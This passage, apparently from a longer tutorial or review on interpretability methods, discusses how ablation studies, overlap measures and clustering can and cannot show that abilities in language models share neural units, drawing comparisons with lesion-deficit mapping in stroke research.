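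### From overlaps to clusters

Filling in a degradation table takes many tests. With 46 tasks, there are 46 × 45 = 2,070 cells off the diagonal. Comparing the selected sets directly is cheaper, and the most common measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Two sets of 1,000 neurons with 200 in common have a Jaccard index of 200/1,800, or 11 per cent, although each set shares 20 per cent of its members. Studies report both kinds of figure, so readers have to check which is being used. If the sets differ in size, the index can be low even when one contains the other. A set of 100 inside a set of 1,000 has an index of 10 per cent, so some researchers divide the number of shared members by the size of the smaller set instead.

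Measuring how many neurons two sets share can't replace ablating them. In the code study, the language sets share no neurons (a Jaccard index of zero) because the rule assigns each neuron to at most one language, yet ablating the C++ neurons clearly harmed performance on Java. Two sets can also share many neurons that contribute little to either ability.

*Hierarchical clustering* uses a table of similarities to sort the abilities into groups. Each ability starts as its own group. The algorithm merges the two most similar groups, recalculates the similarities, and repeats until everything is in one group. Under *average linkage*, the similarity between two groups is the average similarity over all pairs of abilities with one from each group. The merges form a tree, and the researcher cuts it at a height that gives the chosen number of groups.

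The procedure needs a single similarity for each pair, so it can't use an asymmetric table directly. Averaging 0.30 and 0.10 gives 0.20 but loses the direction of the effect. Another option is to correlate columns, which groups targets whose scores drop under the same interventions. This matches co-degradation most closely, but it also groups targets that are only fragile in the same way.

A cluster is only a hypothesis that its members share a unit. An algorithm set to produce four clusters will produce four even from random numbers. Even a genuine cluster may have no common core. For example, three tasks could use 100 neurons each, with every pair sharing 20 neurons but no neuron belonging to all three sets. These tasks will cluster tightly even though no single unit underlies them all. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would have to find the neurons that all members of a cluster share,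 ablate only those, and check that every member gets worse while abilities outside the cluster remain intact.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues measured overlap and ran ablations on models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Their supplement breaks the results down by domain. Overlaps are Jaccard indices, and drops are in percentage points.

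| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop in other tasks of the same domain | Drop in tasks of other domains | Drop in this domain when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
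| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The averages in the last row are weighted towards formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and 380 of the 580 source–target pairs within domains. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average drop within domains from 25.9 points to 19.1. The average drop across domains hardly changes, so the difference between the two is still large.

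In all six models, ablating neurons from the same domain did at least six times as much damage as ablating neurons from other domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Social tasks lost 7.9 points when Han and colleagues ablated neurons chosen for other social tasks and 3.7 when they ablated neurons from other domains, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). The comparison in the other direction was also not significant (p = 0.074).

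Han and colleagues left out the diagonal, reasoning that ablating a task's own neurons would trivially harm it. Without the diagonal, readers can't normalise the table, which makes it harder to interpret. Social tasks may lose only 7.9 points because they share few neurons with each other, or because the method found social neurons poorly, in which case ablating a social task's own neurons would also do little harm. Reporting D(*j*, *j*) would distinguish these two explanations.

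Han and colleagues linked each task to the five others whose neurons overlapped most with its own, applied average-linkage clustering and cut the resulting tree into four clusters. These matched their four domains with an *adjusted Rand index* of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and around 0 means chance agreement. They chose four clusters because neuroscientists distinguish four corresponding brain networks, so the result shows that the best division into four is close to the expected one, but not that four is the natural number of clusters. The clusters are also based only on neuron overlap, and Han and colleagues never ablated the neurons common to a whole cluster.

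The separation between domains depends on the cut-off for top neurons. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with larger and smaller sets. At 0.05 per cent of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them, but at 5 per cent it was only 1.4 times (14.1 against 10.2 per cent). In Qwen2.5-32B, the one model in which they varied the size of the ablation, the smallest ablation lowered performance by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 across them, and the largest lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6. The conclusion that domains use largely distinct neurons therefore applies to the highest-ranked neurons. Even those overlap across domains more than chance would predict. A Jaccard index of 3.0 per cent means that two tasks from different domains share about 6 per cent of their top neurons, while two random sets of this size would share 0.1 per cent.

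**The size of the drops depends on the type of ablation**, though the pattern held across methods. Overwriting neurons for formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B with counterfactual values lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for mean values and 6.2 for zeros. Han and colleagues explain that a counterfactual value actively misleads the model. If the question is 86 + 15, the overwritten neurons carry the activations for 86 + 16, which push the model towards 102. The headline drop of 25.9 points therefore partly measures how strongly these neurons can steer an answer. The smaller figures are probably better estimates of how much worse a task gets without the neurons' information.

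Tasks in the same domain also use similar words and layouts. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks follow one template, with two solved examples and then a new case. To see how much these similarities could explain the clusters, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks again using only the text of the prompts. Counting shared words gave a Rand index of 0.12, and SBERT, a network that measures how similar sentences are in meaning, gave 0.39, both far below 0.78. They also fitted a regression that predicted the overlap between two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether they belonged to the same domain. Domain still mattered, but its coefficient was 0.14 when SBERT measured the similarity and between 0.38 and 0.47 with three cruder measures. Since domain explains less when similarity is measured better, part of the overlap within domains probably comes from the prompts.

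The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative than it looks. The scoring counts a pair of questions only if the model gets both right, so guessing gives 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on language but 3 per cent on formal, 5 on physical and 9 on social reasoning, mostly because it preferred the same answer to both questions in a pair. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can reason. But the version of GPT-2 they used has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1 per cent is about 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison, because it would have the same architecture and number of neurons.

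### Agreement in three languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measure overlap as the share of one set's units that also appear in the other. They find 15 to 23 per cent overlap between different kinds of agreement and 6 to 8 per cent between agreement and other grammar. Han and colleagues' figures, converted to this measure, are close to these, at roughly 23 per cent within domains and 6 per cent across them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' ablations test only how removing the units for one grammatical phenomenon affects that same phenomenon, which is the diagonal of a degradation table and the part that Han and colleagues left out.

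To establish a ceiling for their overlaps, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for a grammatical point in half and selected units from each half separately. The two selections shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units. An overlap of 23 per cent between two kinds of agreement is far above the 1 per cent expected by chance, but far below the overlap found within a single grammatical point.

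Linguists' categories only partly predicted the overlaps. Tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this hat", "these hats") shared 68.9 per cent of their units, and tests of agreement between subjects and verbs shared 40.3 per cent. Tests involving quantifiers shared 2.1 per cent, less than they shared with tests in other categories. No unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 points. The most widely shared unit, in Google's Gemma-3-4B, was in the top 1 per cent for 52.

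Some of the units shared by different kinds of agreement may have nothing to do with grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these swaps made up 13.3 per cent of the agreement units. The lowest overlap between one kind of agreement and the others was only slightly higher, at 15.3 per cent. A unit that reacts to any unexpected word could contribute to both figures.

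They also report that the pattern holds in Russian and Chinese, based only on Gemma. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22 to 26 per cent of their units, while agreement and other grammar shared 16 to 19 per cent. The Chinese evidence is much weaker. Different kinds of agreement shared 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of their units, when chance is 1 per cent, and agreement between nouns and classifiers (words placed between a number and a noun) overlapped less with other agreement than with the rest of the grammar. Tests of the same kind of agreement do overlap in Chinese.

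Ablating the units lowered accuracy by 20.9 per cent in Gemma but by only 0.8 per cent in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Even high overlaps in the DeepSeek model are therefore poor evidence about which units it uses for grammar.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Two 2026 studies looked for the parts of a language model whose loss imitates aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Both targeted the halting speech of Broca's aphasia and the fluent but confused speech of Wernicke's aphasia, and found the two types hard to separate.

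*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* had 11 models tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The researchers removed attention heads until a classifier, trained mainly on patients' transcripts, labelled the output as the intended type of aphasia, and then restored every head they could without losing the label. The resulting Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance, though ties in the ranking of heads may have inflated this overlap. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, the removals that made a story more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

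The paper concludes that the functions behind the two types are entangled, but its follow-up tests suggest something weaker. When the lesioned models answered other prompts, their language was still impaired, yet the classifier found the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. If a lesion produces Broca-like speech in one story and some other impairment everywhere else, it hasn't damaged a stable "Broca" ability. The shared heads are therefore better evidence that some heads matter to language generally than that two particular functions depend on the same heads.

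The same researchers also computed a direction for each type by subtracting the average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from those on patients'. The Broca and Wernicke directions were close to parallel, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90. After the researchers removed what both had in common with aphasia in general, the remainders pointed away from each other (−0.65 to −0.41). This opposition is partly arithmetic, because subtracting something close to the average of two vectors leaves remainders that point in opposite directions. A behavioural test is more persuasive, since adding the directions to intact models produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. The difference between the types therefore seems easier to find in directions than in sets of heads, and a study of heads alone would have missed it.

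*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two related models. OLMo is a dense network, in which every neuron processes every word. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains 64 small networks called experts and a router sends each word to eight of them. The team fine-tuned both models on transcripts of each type of aphasia and ranked neurons or experts by how much they contributed to the training. They also ablated units one at a time and recorded the effect on each category of grammar test, which gave each unit a profile.

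In OLMo, the units linked to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia had very similar profiles, with effects spread over many kinds of grammar. In OLMoE, the profiles were more distinct. The team then destroyed up to 2 per cent of the units in each model and gave it a written version of a clinical language test. OLMo's scores fell to about the same level whichever set of units was targeted, while OLMoE's fell faster when the damage targeted the Wernicke's units than when it targeted the Broca's units. In both models, targeted damage did more harm than random damage of the same size.

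Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that functions overlap more in the dense model. The clinical scores can't establish that, because they combine speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number. A degradation table with one column can show that one kind of damage is worse than another, but it can't show a double dissociation. Separate scores for the four parts of the test would have provided the columns needed to look for one. The grammar profiles are better evidence, but the units in the two models aren't comparable in size. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, each containing many neurons, so destroying 2 per cent of them removes about 20 large components.

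### From one latent to another

All these tables have test scores in their columns. Researchers can make the same kind of measurement inside the network by ablating one SAE latent and recording which latents change in a later layer. Let *f*ᵢ be a latent in an SAE on an earlier layer and *g*ⱼ a latent in an SAE on a later one. Then

T(*i*, *j*) = the average of *g*ⱼ(after ablating *i*) − *g*ⱼ(before), over words on which *f*ᵢ is active.

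Each row of T describes how one latent affects everything measured downstream. If two rows have a high cosine similarity, their latents have similar effects. Two SAEs with 16,384 latents each give a table of 268 million cells, so researchers may have to test a sample or estimate the effects from gradients.

The distance between the layers affects what T measures. The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so a latent in the next layer may change only because it reads the direction that the researcher removed. In that case, the two latents describe the same feature in successive layers. When more layers separate the latents, a change is more likely to reflect computation that depends on the feature.

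An SAE can also make two features share a latent when the network represents them separately. Suppose a network represents "this word names an animal" along a direction **a**, and "this word is *elephant*" along a perpendicular direction **e**. Both features are present on the word "elephant", so an SAE with one latent for each would need two active latents. SAE training penalises active latents, so the SAE can instead learn an elephant latent that writes **a** + **e**, and an animal latent that writes **a** and is active on every animal *except* elephants. Only one of these latents is then active on "elephant". This is called *feature absorption*.

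Now suppose the later SAE has one latent that reads **a** and another that reads **e**. Ablating the elephant latent lowers both, giving the row (−1, −1). Ablating the animal latent on the word "tiger" lowers only the one that reads **a**, giving the row (−1, 0). The cosine between the rows is 0.71, even though the two ablated latents are never active on the same word. The two features degrade together in the first row because they share the SAE's elephant latent. Their directions in the network are perpendicular, and subtracting **e** alone would leave **a** untouched, but the row can look like co-degradation caused by a shared representation in the network.

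The later SAE can also hide the connection. If it has learned its own elephant latent and an animal latent with the same exception, ablating the earlier elephant latent will change only the later elephant latent, and ablating the earlier animal latent will change only the later animal latent. The rows then have a cosine of zero, even though the network is the same and only the dictionary used to describe it has changed.

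Two unrelated latents can also have similar rows because they feed the same later step. A latent for "miles" and one for "kilometres" might both raise a later latent for distance without sharing a direction. Researchers should therefore compare the directions the two latents write along, and repeat the measurement with an SAE trained from a different random initialization. Removing the directions as well as the latents would show whether the features still degrade together when the test doesn't depend on how the SAE groups them.

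## Checking for general damage and for damage that hits several units

Two abilities can get worse together without sharing anything, either because the damage made the whole network worse or because it hit a separate unit for each ability. Degradation tables and clusters can't rule out either explanation by themselves, so researchers need further comparisons. In the table below, a researcher has damaged the units selected for ability A and found that ability B got worse too.

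| Control | Result that supports a specific link | What that result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the same number of random units | B drops much less | Losing this many units would harm B whichever they were |
| Ablate random units with the same total effect on the activations | B drops much less | A's units harm B only because they are more active than most |
| Ablate the units ranked just below A's | B drops much less | Any busy units in the same layers would harm B |
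| Repeat with smaller and larger doses | B drops at doses that leave most abilities intact | B drops only when the network is close to collapse |
| Find different damage that lowers overall performance equally | B drops much less | B simply follows the network's general quality |
| Correct scores for guessing and match difficulty | The pattern of drops stays the same | The pattern comes from the tests, not the network |
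| Test an unrelated ability | It survives | The damage harms everything |

Even if B's drop passes all seven, the damage may have hit two separate units.

### Random units of equal number and size

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, studied neurons that respond to the same input in different languages. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, an open multilingual model, translations of each test item and called a neuron "all-shared" if it was active at the end of the prompt in every language. Then they set different groups of neurons to zero and measured the model's percentage scores on two tests. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. In the other test, it reads a made-up fact in English and answers a question about it in another language.

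| Neurons set to zero | XNLI, English | XNLI, German | Made-up facts, English | Made-up facts, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 41.8 | 96.2 | 30.6 |
| All-shared (9 to 10% of neurons) | 16.7 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| Active in some languages (10 to 13%) | 52.9 | 40.4 | 90.2 | 25.4 |
| Random 5% | 53.2 | 42.2 | 96.1 | 0.8 |
| Random 25% | 52.6 | 41.7 | 91.5 | 1.1 |

On XNLI, ablating the all-shared neurons did far more harm than ablating a larger number of random ones. But this comparison controls only for the number of neurons. About 77 per cent of neurons were inactive in every language on this test, so a random set consists mostly of neurons that contributed little. The all-shared neurons had the highest average contribution, measured as the size of a neuron's activation times the length of the vector it writes to the residual stream. A fairer control would add random neurons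 until their total contribution equalled that of the all-shared set.

The Russian column shows that running the control on only one task can mislead. Zeroing a random 5 per cent of neurons did slightly more harm there than zeroing the all-shared neurons, so the drop in the Russian score isn't evidence that the all-shared neurons are special. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of random deactivation as minimal, which is true of XNLI but not of this test. Zeroing five times as many random neurons made the Russian score no worse, so the number of zeroed neurons probably didn't cause the drop.

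The XNLI scores also suggest general damage. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that had only lost the ability to compare sentences would still score about 33 per cent by guessing. Without its all-shared neurons, the model scored between 1.4 and 16.7 per cent in the nine languages tested, probably because it had stopped giving any of the permitted answers on most items.

Treating these neurons as one shared unit is also a problem because almost no neuron kept the same classification across all the items in a test. The all-shared neurons for one sentence therefore differ from those for the next. The experiment shows that neurons active in every language matter for the item being tested, but it doesn't identify a fixed set that all the languages use.

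When an intervention acts on activation vectors, researchers can match the size of the change exactly. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did this for two kinds of damage to Pythia-410M, a small open model. They either changed the length of each activation vector **h** or turned it in a random direction, and made both changes move the vector by the same distance δ. To change the length, they multiplied **h** by 1 + δ/‖**h**‖ or 1 − δ/‖**h**‖. To change the direction, they rotated it by the angle θ for which

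δ = 2‖**h**‖ sin(θ/2).

Moving a vector of length 20 by a distance of 5 means multiplying it by 1.25 or 0.75, or turning it by about 14 degrees. They applied the damage in eight middle layers and measured loss on ordinary text and accuracy on subject–verb agreement. The intact model scored 89.5 per cent on agreement, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Distance δ | Rise in loss: length changed | Rise in loss: direction changed | Agreement accuracy: length changed | Agreement accuracy: direction changed |
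|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Changing the direction raised the loss more, while changing the length did more harm to agreement. Both changes began at a distance of 5, but by the final layer they had grown to 38.9 for length and 123.8 for direction. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this unequal growth partly explains the difference in loss. They also point out that a network is more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others, so equal distances may not be equally disruptive even at the start. In TinyLlama, a model that rescales its activations by a different rule, the result for loss reversed, and small changes in length did about five times as much damage as small changes in direction.

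### Next-ranked units and several doses

Random units can be a weak comparison even when their total effect matches, because the units selected for A may, for instance, be concentrated in a few layers or respond to an unusually wide range of inputs. The units ranked just below them are more likely to share these properties, so a researcher who selected the top 100 neurons for A can ablate those ranked 101 to 200 as a control.

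The result is easiest to read with several blocks. Here is an invented example, with drops in percentage points.

| Neurons ablated, by rank for A | Drop in A | Drop in B, first possibility | Drop in B, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| 101–200 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 201–300 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

If B's drops shrink along with A's, B depends most on the neurons that matter most to A. If they stay at about 12 points, the harm to B doesn't depend on how important the neurons are to A. Ablating only the top 100 would produce a 12-point drop in B in both cases. Testing only one lower block is risky because its neurons may belong to the same mechanism as the top ones. Harm from that block could then mean that the original cut-off was too strict, not that the damage was general.

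Varying the amount of damage guards against drawing conclusions from a network that has collapsed. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* looked for weights needed for English, Chinese and French alike. The study trained six models further on novels in each language and scored every weight by multiplying its size by the sum of its absolute gradients during training. It then added the three scores for each weight, selected the top 1 per cent in every layer and component as the "core", and set those weights to zero.

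In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 words and word fragments, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did far worse because it assigned high probability to wrong words.

Other measures also fell in all three languages, which isn't surprising after such a collapse. Classifiers that read sentence length and grammatical structure from the model's activations became less accurate. The activations also became worse at predicting brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince*, with the correlation between predicted and recorded activity falling by 60 per cent on average. The researchers argue against general damage by comparing these results with those of random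 lesions and by noting that the losses in brain prediction were concentrated in language areas, but they admit this evidence is incomplete. For a stricter test, they propose varying the percentage of weights removed and comparing lesions that harm next-word prediction equally.

The selection rule also makes joint harm likely, because adding the scores favours weights that matter to several languages. But a weight with a high total may matter to only one language. A weight that scores 9 for English and 0 for the other two languages has the same total as one that scores 3 for all three. Ranking weights by their lowest score across the three languages would distinguish them, since the first would score 0 and the second 3.

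The same study's smaller effects are better evidence about sharing. The researchers also removed the 1 per cent of weights whose importance ranking was highest for one language relative to the other two. Predictions of brain activity worsened most for native speakers of the targeted language. Removing the English or French weights also worsened predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers. Because the models still worked, this partial overlap between English and French is harder to explain by general damage.

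Large doses can also hide a real difference. In Vardhan and Teja's experiment, changing a vector's direction by a distance of 1 raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing its length. At a distance of 20, the largest tested, the ratio was only 1.4 because both kinds of damage had brought the model close to its worst possible performance.

### Equal overall performance, guessing and difficulty

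A weaker network is likely to do worse at most things, so researchers should compare kinds of damage that weaken it by the same amount. Vardhan and Teja's figures allow a rough comparison. Changing the length by 10 raised the loss by 3.26 and left agreement accuracy at 56.0 per cent. Changing the direction by 5 raised the loss slightly more, by 3.76, but agreement accuracy was still 87.9 per cent. A higher loss alone therefore can't explain the fall in agreement accuracy.

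This is a double dissociation, but it doesn't show that the two abilities have separate units, since every activation vector has both a length and a direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the length helps track how deep a word sits in a sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation between length and depth was weak in the intact model (0.14) and fell to 0.04 after they changed the lengths. So two kinds of damage to the same vectors can produce a double dissociation if those vectors support the two abilities in different ways.

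Scores also need a correction for guessing. If *g* is the score from guessing, the proportion of an ability that remains is roughly

*R* = (score after damage − *g*) / (score before damage − *g*).

When agreement accuracy fell from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, the model kept 77 per cent of its raw score but only 48 per cent of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50 per cent. On a test with ten options, the same fall would leave 74 per cent of the advantage. When scores are at the ceiling, by contrast, an ability can weaken a good deal before the model gets any answers wrong.

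Researchers can reduce both problems by recording the *margin*, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for the highest-scoring wrong one. Margins keep changing when accuracy is stuck at 50 or 100 per cent. They also let researchers match difficulty. If the intact model answers A's questions by wide margins and B's by narrow ones, B will look more fragile under almost any damage, so researchers should compare items with similar margins.

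The unrelated task should use the same format as the targets and have similar margins, and the intact network should score well above guessing on it. If the network was already guessing, its performance can't get worse, so an unchanged score isn't evidence against general damage.

### Two directions that overlap

Damage that passes all these checks can still affect two separate units, most simply when their directions overlap. Suppose A's feature lies along **u** and B's along **v**, where both are unit vectors and their cosine similarity is *c*. When only B is active, with strength *b*, projecting out **u** still lowers B's readout to *b*(1 − *c*²). The middle column of the table gives the share of B's strength that remains.

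| Cosine *c* | B keeps, after removing A's direction | A keeps, after removing only what it doesn't share with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 81% |

The last column suggests a way to test whether the two are separate. The researcher removes only the part of **u** that is perpendicular to **v**, which is the direction (**u** − *c***v**)/√(1 − *c*²). This leaves B's readout intact and reduces A's strength to *c*² of its original value. At a cosine of 0.3, A loses 91 per cent of its strength, so the two are easy to separate. At 0.9, A loses only 19 per cent, and it makes little practical difference whether **u** and **v** are called two overlapping directions or one shared direction with small variations.

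The choice of inputs also matters, because measuring B on inputs that contain A exaggerates the harm. If A is active with strength *a*, it adds *ac* to B's readout, which then starts at *b* + *ac*. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the readout falls from 1.3 to 0.91, a drop of 30 per cent instead of 9.

A 9 per cent loss of strength can reduce accuracy by much more than 9 per cent. Suppose the right answer has a score of 10, all of it from B's feature, and the best wrong answer has 9.5. After the projection, the right answer has 9.1, so the model gets the question wrong. If every question in the test were this close, accuracy would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

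Small overlaps also add up when an intervention removes many directions. After the removal of *k* perpendicular directions with cosines *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, B keeps

1 − (*c*₁² + … + *c*ₖ²)

of its strength. Fifty directions that each have a cosine of 0.1 with B remove half of it, although removing any one of them alone would cost 1 per cent. For comparison, 50 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would remove 50/4,096, or about 1.2 per cent, on average. A much larger loss shows that the directions removed overlap with B more than chance predicts, but not that any one of them is a unit B shares with A.

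### Lesions that follow blood vessels

Neurologists can't avoid a version of this problem, because stroke damage follows the arteries. In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) combined real lesions with invented deficits to measure how badly this misleads researchers. They divided scans of 581 stroke patients into small cubes called voxels. For each of 90,469 voxels, they supposed that it alone supported some ability and labelled a patient as impaired if the lesion included it. Then they ran the standard analysis, which tests every voxel separately for an association with the impairment.

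The centre of the region that the analysis identified was on average 15.7 millimetres from the true voxel, far enough to fall in a different lobe. The errors tended to point along the branches of the arteries. A stroke that destroys the critical voxel usually also destroys the same neighbours, so the analysis associates those neighbours with a deficit that damage to them did not cause. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (2018) explains that these associations reflect the structure of the lesions, not the functional structure of the brain.

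Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit with two independent causes. A patient had a 90 per cent chance of impairment if the lesion covered at least a fifth of either of two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. The standard analysis placed the centre of the critical region in the superior temporal gyrus, which played no part in the simulated deficit. Some researchers had linked those two areas to spatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of their surroundings, while others had placed its cause in the superior temporal gyrus. The simulation shows that damage to two separate areas can look like damage to a single area somewhere else, though it doesn't settle who was right about neglect.

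Studying more patients doesn't help, because their lesions follow the same arteries and the error repeats. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a reply to critics, Nachev (2014) stressed that the error comes mainly from the structure of the lesions, so it arises even if an ability depends on one small area. To correct it, he and his colleagues proposed analysing all voxels together. A classifier trained on whole patterns of damage found both critical areas in the two-area simulation.

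A later test, *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024), used the same 581 lesions, divided into 41 brain areas, and made one area at a time responsible for an ability. Comparing patients with and without damage to each area always identified the responsible area, but also wrongly implicated about half of the other 40. Adjusting for total lesion size raised the proportion of areas classified correctly from 48 to 71 per cent. Two methods that considered all areas jointly classified every area correctly.

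But joint analysis is only a partial solution. When two areas contributed to the ability and partial damage caused partial loss, the joint methods' accuracy fell to 52–64 per cent in two of the three arrangements that Zavaglia and colleagues tried. They also cite earlier comparisons in which joint methods had no clear advantage or still misplaced functions along the blood vessels. In 2023, *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* still described the voxel-by-voxel approach as the most popular.

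An intervention on a neural network can have its own equivalent of an artery. If the procedure always removes certain units together, then whatever depends on any of them will fall together. To separate the units' effects, researchers can ablate many random subsets and fit

drop in B = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if unit *i* was in the ablated subset and 0 if it wasn't. If the same units have large coefficients for A and B, the two abilities probably depend on the same units. If different units do, the original intervention probably hit them separately.

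### Removing weights that few inputs need

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for these checks, because one edit harmed several abilities and left others almost untouched. The edit was meant to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training data. The method uses the *curvature* of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A memorised passage typically has high curvature in some direction, since a small change to the right weights spoils the recitation. Because different passages depend on different directions, each of those directions has low curvature when averaged over a lot of text, while directions that most text relies on still have high curvature.

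To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix *W*, they ran about 20 million tokens (words and word fragments) through the model. They recorded the activations **a** that entered the matrix and the gradients **g** of the loss at its output, and computed two matrices:

*A* = E[**aa**ᵀ] and *G* = E[**gg**ᵀ].

The eigenvectors **v**ⱼ of *A* are perpendicular input directions, and their eigenvalues μⱼ measure how strongly the model uses them. The eigenvectors **u**ᵢ of *G* are output directions, and their eigenvalues λᵢ measure how much the loss responds to them. The weight matrix can then be written as a sum of components,

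*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ**u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ, with *C*ᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀ*W***v**ⱼ,

and the estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ.

Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they had 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, output eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and input eigenvalues of 5 and 1 give four components with curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The largest accounts for 76 per cent of the total, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three, however large their coefficients in *W* are. The team applied this edit to two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers.

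| Kind of task | Performance kept, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One word problem shows how narrow the loss could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its reasoning matched the original model's word for word until the last step. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's answers were so close to the original's.

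They argue that arithmetic and recall from memory rely heavily on specialised directions, each useful for a narrow range of inputs, and that the edit removed many of these at once. On this reading, the abilities fell together because the directions they rely on have low curvature, and they need not depend on one shared unit. Three alternatives need checking: the tests exaggerated the pattern, the edit caused general damage, or it removed one unit that several of these abilities share.

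The choice of test affects how severe the damage looks. A passage from the training data counted as recited only if the model got all 48 of its final tokens right. If the edit left each token with a 95 per cent chance of being right, only 8.5 per cent of passages would count. Memorised text would then look far more fragile than a multiple-choice task, even if the damage were mild. The strictness of this test can't explain everything, since the model also recited only 16 per cent of famous quotations, where it had to get just eight tokens right.

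On three tests of tracking objects as people swap them, with three, five and seven options, the intact model scored 34.8, 20.4 and 15.2 per cent. Guessing gives almost exactly the same scores, so the lack of a drop after editing is not evidence that reasoning survived. Other tests provide better evidence. Accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, and accuracy on putting five objects in order stayed at 40.4 per cent, twice the level of guessing. Correcting for guessing widens the gap with arithmetic. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in which most questions have ten options, the edited model kept 68 per cent of its raw score but only about 44 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Its score on the computer science part hardly changed.

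General damage is also a poor explanation, because a different edit that raised perplexity by a similar amount had different effects. BalancedSubnet, an existing method, learns which weights to remove so that the model forgets chosen passages but still predicts other text. It raised perplexity from 19.0 to 23.6, compared with 22.8 after the curvature edit.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
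|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Recognising the right order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Judging whether statements about sport are plausible | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

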